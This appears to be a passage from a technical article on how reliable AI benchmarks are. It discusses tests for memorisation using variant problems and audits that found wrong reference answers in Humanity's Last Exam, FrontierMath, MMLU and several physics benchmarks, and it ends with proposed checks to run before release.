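Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score falls by 35 points between the first column and the third. Changing the numbers accounts for 14 of these, and requiring a correct answer to every variant accounts for the other 21. The 14-point drop may reflect memorisation, since the model could complete more than half of MATH-500 from partial questions. However, its score on the original problems had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so this experiment alone provides only moderate evidence.

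The 21-point drop is weak evidence of memorisation, because the model's score would also have fallen if it had needed five correct answers in five attempts at each unchanged original. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have dropped from 36.9% to 0.7%. It would have stayed at 36.9% only if the model always solved some problems and never solved the rest. A fair test would compare the score on five variants with the score on five attempts at the original.

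The measured loss depends heavily on the scoring rule. Yao and colleagues report that six small models lost an average of 48%, 59% and 73% of their scores on the three competitions when every variant had to be right. When scores were averaged over variants, the same models lost 15%, 16% and 14%. By the second measure, the loss was about as large on AIME 2025 as on the two older competitions, although the models had much less chance to memorise AIME 2025. This suggests that the variants may be slightly harder than the original problems, though some of the AIME 2025 scores were too low to measure the loss precisely.

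All-correct scores are still useful when compared with the predictions in the last column. Every model in the table scores higher than predicted, which means that its failures cluster on certain problems. GPT-4o, for example, got 57% of the MATH problems right with all five sets of numbers, twice the predicted share. The templates a model regularly fails are a better guide to gaps in its understanding than its total score.

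All 33 models on RV-Bench did worse on the variants than on the originals. Hong and colleagues controlled the difficulty of their templates by hand and report no significant rise in calculation errors, but the triangle template shows that some variants need more work than the original. They also graded by exact text, so an answer of 0.848 instead of 0.85 would count as wrong. The drops of 5 to 8 points for the best models on MATH are therefore an upper estimate of what memorisation contributed.

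Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, measures the gap between solving a problem once and solving it every time. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and succeeded at least once in four attempts on every group. When all four attempts had to succeed, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the at-least-once and all-four scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

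Kelly and colleagues wrote the starting prompts themselves and had not published them, so memorisation of the originals can't explain this gap. Independent errors could nearly explain it, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four in a row right 89% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text. The gap may also be wider than on everyday tasks, because each starting prompt had to make at least one of five current models fail at least once in four attempts.

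### Choosing the variants

Random variants can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because they may miss the values that are hardest for it. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searches a template for difficult values. It compares a model's reply to each variant with the model's correct replies to other variants of the same template, and treats an unusual reply as a sign of difficulty. It then changes one variable at a time to find variants that produce more unusual replies.

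The variants it found lowered scores by up to five times as much as random variants did. The models tested were from 2024 and had 3 to 72 billion parameters, so current models may have fewer weak spots. The result is also a worst case and shouldn't be compared with an average score on the original problems. Any model that fails occasionally will score worse on questions chosen because it is likely to fail them.

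### Training on the template

Changing the numbers in a published template stops a model from reusing memorised answers, but the model can still learn the method. A developer can generate thousands of variants from the template and train a model on them. The model may then solve the problem with any new numbers by following a fixed routine.

Researchers have already trained models on variants of known problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 variants from 50 templates with one added condition. The model got slightly better at other problems with one added condition and worse at problems with two. Mondorf and colleagues made models more consistent by training them on variants, and the gains were more dependable when the variants were difficult. Zhao and colleagues raised scores on several mathematics benchmarks by training on reversed problems. Some of these gains may reflect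 real mathematical ability, but how much can't be judged from scores on the same kind of variant.

If a model had trained on the two-burn probe template, its score on new gravitational parameters and orbits would mostly measure how well it had learned the routine. The three-burn version would be a better test, because a model that followed the routine would answer 2.989 km/s instead of the correct 2.875 km/s. But the three-burn version would have the same weakness once it became a public template, so designers need to keep some templates private and continue to write problems that need new methods.

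## Wrong reference answers and what audits found

A newly written problem can't be in any model's training data, but often only its author has worked out the reference answer. A fixed answer removes ambiguity from grading only if it is right. Since 2025, auditors of well-known benchmarks have found faults in anywhere from about 2% to more than half of the items.

### How wrong answers arise

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, by a team led from Yale University, reports an audit in which physicists re-examined questions from six benchmarks. Most of the examples below come from that audit. PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics are large collections of existing physics problems.

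| Source of error | Question | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty derivation | Find the lowest possible speed of a medium that two spacecraft travel through (PHYBench) | The reference formula always simplifies to zero |
| Arithmetic slip | Find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) from the angles between four stars (Humanity's Last Exam) | The stored answer is −√2 instead of 2 − √2 |
| Copying error | Find the probability that an average falls in a given range (*ISOSCI*) | The stored answer, 0.6247, belongs to the partner problem |
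| Missing assumption | Find the lowest energy of a small grid of quantum spins (CritPt) | Two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four |
| Missing data | Choose an electron's time of flight from three options (PRISM-Physics) | The question gives no distance or speed |
| Loose wording | Can a lightly damped particle get back to its resting position sooner than a critically damped one? (UGPhysics) | The stored "no" holds only if the particle may not overshoot |

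Two of these answers fail simple checks. One minus a cosine is never negative, so the ratio for the stars can't be −√2. The spacecraft formula gives a speed of zero even when the two spacecraft have different speeds, which is impossible because both move equally fast relative to the medium. The time-of-flight question probably lost its data when someone cut it out of a longer exercise.

### The effect on scores

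Suppose a share e of the reference answers is wrong, and the errors fall equally on questions a model can and can't solve. A model with true accuracy a loses the point on a share e of its correct answers, so:

observed score ≈ a(1 − e)

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model with 90% true accuracy scores 85.5%, and a perfect model scores 95%. The gap between any two models shrinks by 5%, so their order should stay the same.

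The formula does not account for models that give the same wrong answer as the question's author. If a model does this on a share m of the faulty items, its score rises by m × e. With numerical answers, such a match usually means that the model made the author's mistake or memorised the stored answer. Known errors can therefore help detect contamination. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong and a model scores 95%, it must have matched at least half of the wrong ones.

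### Why filters for hard questions collect errors

Designers who want a hard benchmark often keep only the questions that current models fail. A question with a wrong reference answer usually passes this filter, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong.

Take 100 draft questions, five of them with wrong answers, and a model that solves 80% of the sound ones. It fails 19 of the 95 sound questions and appears to fail all five faulty ones. The designer keeps 24 questions, and 5 of those 24, or 21%, are faulty. In general:

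faulty share of retained items = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Sound drafts the model solves | Faulty share of retained items, if 5% of drafts are faulty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 98% | 72% |

A stronger filtering model therefore leaves a worse set of questions. The same arithmetic applies to a finished benchmark. When a model with 98% true accuracy takes a test in which 5% of the reference answers are wrong, 72% of its recorded failures are correct answers marked wrong.

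The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI used such a filter to build Humanity's Last Exam. They rejected questions that models answered correctly and sent the rest through two stages of expert review, followed by a period of public corrections (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The review was the main protection against wrong answers, but it was light, since reviewers didn't have to verify a question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

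### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used its own tools and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% of the reference answers (±3.7 percentage points). FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models fail. It also released a version that The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes as smaller and vetted.

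One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases omit it.

Scale AI then ran its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. It argued that this was normal for difficult benchmarks because specialists often disagree on complex questions. It said the figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between Scale AI's 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore comes from how many experts have to object. Final-answer grading treats one side of a dispute as right, so frequent disagreement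 among experts is a reason to leave a question out, even though its reference answer may be correct.

The Yale-led team found even more faults in the physics questions, where at least 86 of the 202 text-only ones (43%) were faulty. This is a minimum because the team hadn't checked the questions that its test model got right. If the filtering models had solved, and so eliminated, 80% of the sound drafts, a fault rate of 13% among the drafts would have been enough to produce the 43%.

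The revised version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

### The FrontierMath revision

Problems written and reviewed by experts can also have wrong answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but had people review the problems thoroughly before it published new scores.

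The revised version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the original set.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The final count is higher than the number the AI-assisted review had flagged by May, so the first pass must have missed some errors. The problems take a researcher hours or days to solve, so a full check by a second mathematician is expensive.

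Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar, as a(1 − e) predicts when errors affect every model about equally. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. With the same ability, it would have scored only about 50% on Tiers 1–3 of the old version if it had lost a point for every fault.

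### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

The Yale-led team separated three causes of a recorded failure: the model's answer was wrong, the grader rejected a correct answer, or the question or reference answer was faulty. On four benchmarks, they reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in a preliminary run. They attributed 143 of these 250 failures to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model.

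They then removed the faulty questions from these four sets and graded new replies with an LLM judge. The other two sets were CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions on condensed matter theory. In both, specialists reviewed questions regardless of what the model had answered, and repaired faulty ones where they could. The table shows average scores per attempt.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after | Gemini 3.1 Pro before | Gemini 3.1 Pro after |
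|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 11.3% | 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 90.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 41.0% | 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50.5% | 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 17.7% | 54.6% |

The increases have different causes. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the increase came from replacing rule-based graders that rejected equivalent formulas. PHYBench's grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the reference answer was √6P/18. Its errors had also put Gemini 20 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, a lead that disappeared with the new grader.

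On Humanity's Last Exam, removing questions can explain the whole increase in GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If the model had scored zero on the 86 removed questions, dropping them would have raised its score from 47.3% to about 82%. The new score is therefore fair only if those questions were faulty, and the physicists who reviewed them didn't always agree that they were. These reviewers were PhD students who saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two of them independently reviewed 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24. In 13 of these disagreements, one attributed the failure to the benchmark and the other to the model. A third reviewer made the final decision, but even if all 13 had been counted as model errors, the corrected score would still be about 71%.

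Repairing 29 questions in CMT-Benchmark, by adding missing assumptions or correcting answers, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 26 points. This is the clearest evidence about faulty questions and answers, because the team used the same grader before and after the repairs and removed only one other question. However, deciding what a question's author meant still takes judgement.

CritPt shows the largest gap between an official score and a corrected one. Its official answers are secret, so the specialists worked out their own. Graded against those answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they examined, before they repaired any of the wording. The model's official score was equivalent to solving about 22.6 of the 70 challenges, which would be only 40% of the 56 even if all the solved challenges were among them. At least 42 points of the difference must therefore come from something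 other than the wording.

The team suspects the official grading, but the gap between the two scores could also come from wrong official answers or from possible differences in the tools the model had in each test. Telling these explanations apart would require the official answers and the marks for each question. Some evidence supports the higher score. Anthropic had experts correct 31 CritPt problem statements for its own use, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) also notes that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than 32% on the official version. When a benchmark's top score levels off far below 100% while models improve elsewhere, its designers should check the answers.

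### Using agreement between models to find errors

Experts can't re-solve every question in a large benchmark, so researchers use models to choose which ones to check. If many models give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer, the reference answer may be wrong.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option and the answer key listed a different one. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found 34 of the 63 errors.

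One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The reference answer was that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

If every model disagrees with a stored MMLU answer, that is a good sign the answer is wrong, but this check misses most errors. It found only 34 (40%) of 85 errors that MMLU-Redux had corrected. An error goes undetected if even one model gives the stored answer, and a model that has memorised the wrong answer may well do so. If the check finds 40% of errors in general, the 63 it found among 5,406 stored answers imply that about 158 (3%) are wrong.

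Flagging questions where the models all give the same answer and it differs from the reference is less reliable when the questions are hard for the models. In a hypothetical easy set, 2% of the reference answers are wrong. The models all give the right answer to 40% of those questions, and they all give the same wrong answer to 0.1% of the other questions. Then 89% of the flagged questions have a wrong reference answer. If the hard set has 5% wrong reference answers and the models share a mistake on 10% of the other questions, with the 40% unchanged, that share falls to 17%.

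Experiments confirm that models often share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two of the three models tested were wrong on the same question about an image, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. The researchers therefore call the questions flagged this way candidates for review, not errors. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), sets of eight model answers were unanimous on more than half the questions in three medical collections, and 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On the harder MedXpertQA, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. Faulty reference answers may account for some of these apparent mistakes, but they can hardly explain a figure of 79%.

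Other methods also use models only to narrow the search. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes one that flags questions by combining statistical signs with a language model's assessment. One common statistical sign of a wrong reference answer is that strong models fail a question that weak ones pass. People then review the flagged questions, and across nine benchmarks 84% of them had real faults.

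### The risk of correcting answers towards the models

An auditor who replaces reference answers with whatever the models agree on will raise scores whether or not the models are right. Agreement among repeated attempts by one model is especially weak evidence. The Yale-led team describes a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, on which all four of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts made the same mistake. They applied the rule about the fragments' centre of mass to where the fragments land, which is invalid because the fragments can land at different times. The reference answer was correct, so replacing it with the model's answer would have introduced an error.

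Reviewing only a model's failures also favours that model, because the review can find wrong reference answers that lowered its score but not those that it matched. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% before the audit, and Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 both scored 47.0%. The team chose questions for review from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.7%, Fable 5 75.7% and Kimi K3 72.8%. With only 116 questions left, chance could explain these gaps, but they are in the direction this selection would produce. Reviewing every question that any of the three had failed would have been fairer.

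Sometimes the model is right and the experts are wrong. According to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), GPT-6 Astra initially solved nearly 90% of the unpublished physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. The organisers gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), from the Chinese science outlet 果壳, reports that the model replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions and pointed out subtle errors in several of them. After the organisers rechecked the solutions, its score rose to 49 out of 50. A reply like this is useful because it identifies a particular step that a physicist can check.

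Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to limit the models' influence on their audit of their medical exam questions. They selected 612 questions, including all 107 that none of their 12 models had solved and, as a control, 60 that every model had solved. Claude Opus 5.5 had to answer each question before judging the stored answer, and it didn't see the other models' replies. A second reviewer, told to defend the stored answer, then re-examined every objection and upheld 125 of the first 136.

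Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. Of the 60 faulty questions on which the leading models had disagreed, only four had a plainly wrong stored answer, while 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, 15 had another equally defensible answer and two were out of date. The procedure is careful, but the first auditor was a language model, so it may make the same mistakes as the models being tested.

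Asking models to reconsider is a weak safeguard. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling models to argue against their shared answer changed none of 746 verdicts. Showing them contrary evidence from other documents overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong verdicts and 3% to 6% of the right ones, so evidence helps to separate the two, but most of the wrong verdicts did not change.

### Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews

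Readers of a leaderboard rarely know whether anyone has checked the answers behind it. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch grades each benchmark as Verified or Flawed, or records that it has too little information to decide. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced one new Verified grade, three Flawed grades, and four benchmarks with too little information for a verdict.

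Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, and Epoch doesn't say that it chose them at random. Epoch also publishes benchmarks that compete with some of those it might review, so outside checks of its verdicts would be valuable. Still, the four undecided cases show that outsiders can do little to check a benchmark when its designers publish too little about it.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the audit results, any hidden requirements the grading assumes, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. The proposal is about coding tests, but a second score would be just as useful in physics, where readers could see how much of a model's apparent weakness comes from faulty questions.

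### Checking answers before release

Most of the errors in these audits were in questions that had already passed some kind of review. A stronger check before release could go as follows:

1. The author writes out the full derivation and a program that calculates the answer, then tries extreme values. For the probe item, the total should fall to zero when the two orbits are the same size.
2. A second expert solves the problem from the question alone, without seeing the reference answer. If each of them makes a mistake on 5% of items, independently of the other, both will be wrong on only 0.25%. A solver who received the probe item without its sentence about the direction of the burns might return 1.770 km/s and expose the loophole.
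3. The two compare their assumptions as well as their answers, and the author adds any missing assumption to the question.
4. Several models from different companies try every item. Reviewers examine the items that no model solves, those where models agree on a different answer, and a random sample of the rest. They see the competing answers without knowing which one is the reference answer.
5. The author changes an answer only when a reviewer supplies a derivation or source that supports the change, and drops the item if experts still disagree.
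6. Someone runs the grader on the reference answer, on the same answer in other forms and units, and on the results of likely mistakes.
7. Other experts fully re-solve a random sample of the finished items. If they find no errors in n items, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 60 only rules out rates above about 5%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.
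8. The designers publish the results of these checks with a version number, offer a way to report errors, and rerun older models whenever they correct the answers.

Solving each problem twice is slow when one takes days, but a smaller set of checked items is usually better than a larger unchecked set. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%. On 100 items with correct answers, its score has a standard error of 4 points. On 300 items with 20% wrong answers, the standard error is under 3 points, but the expected score is 64%, and adding more items of the same quality won't bring it closer to 80%.
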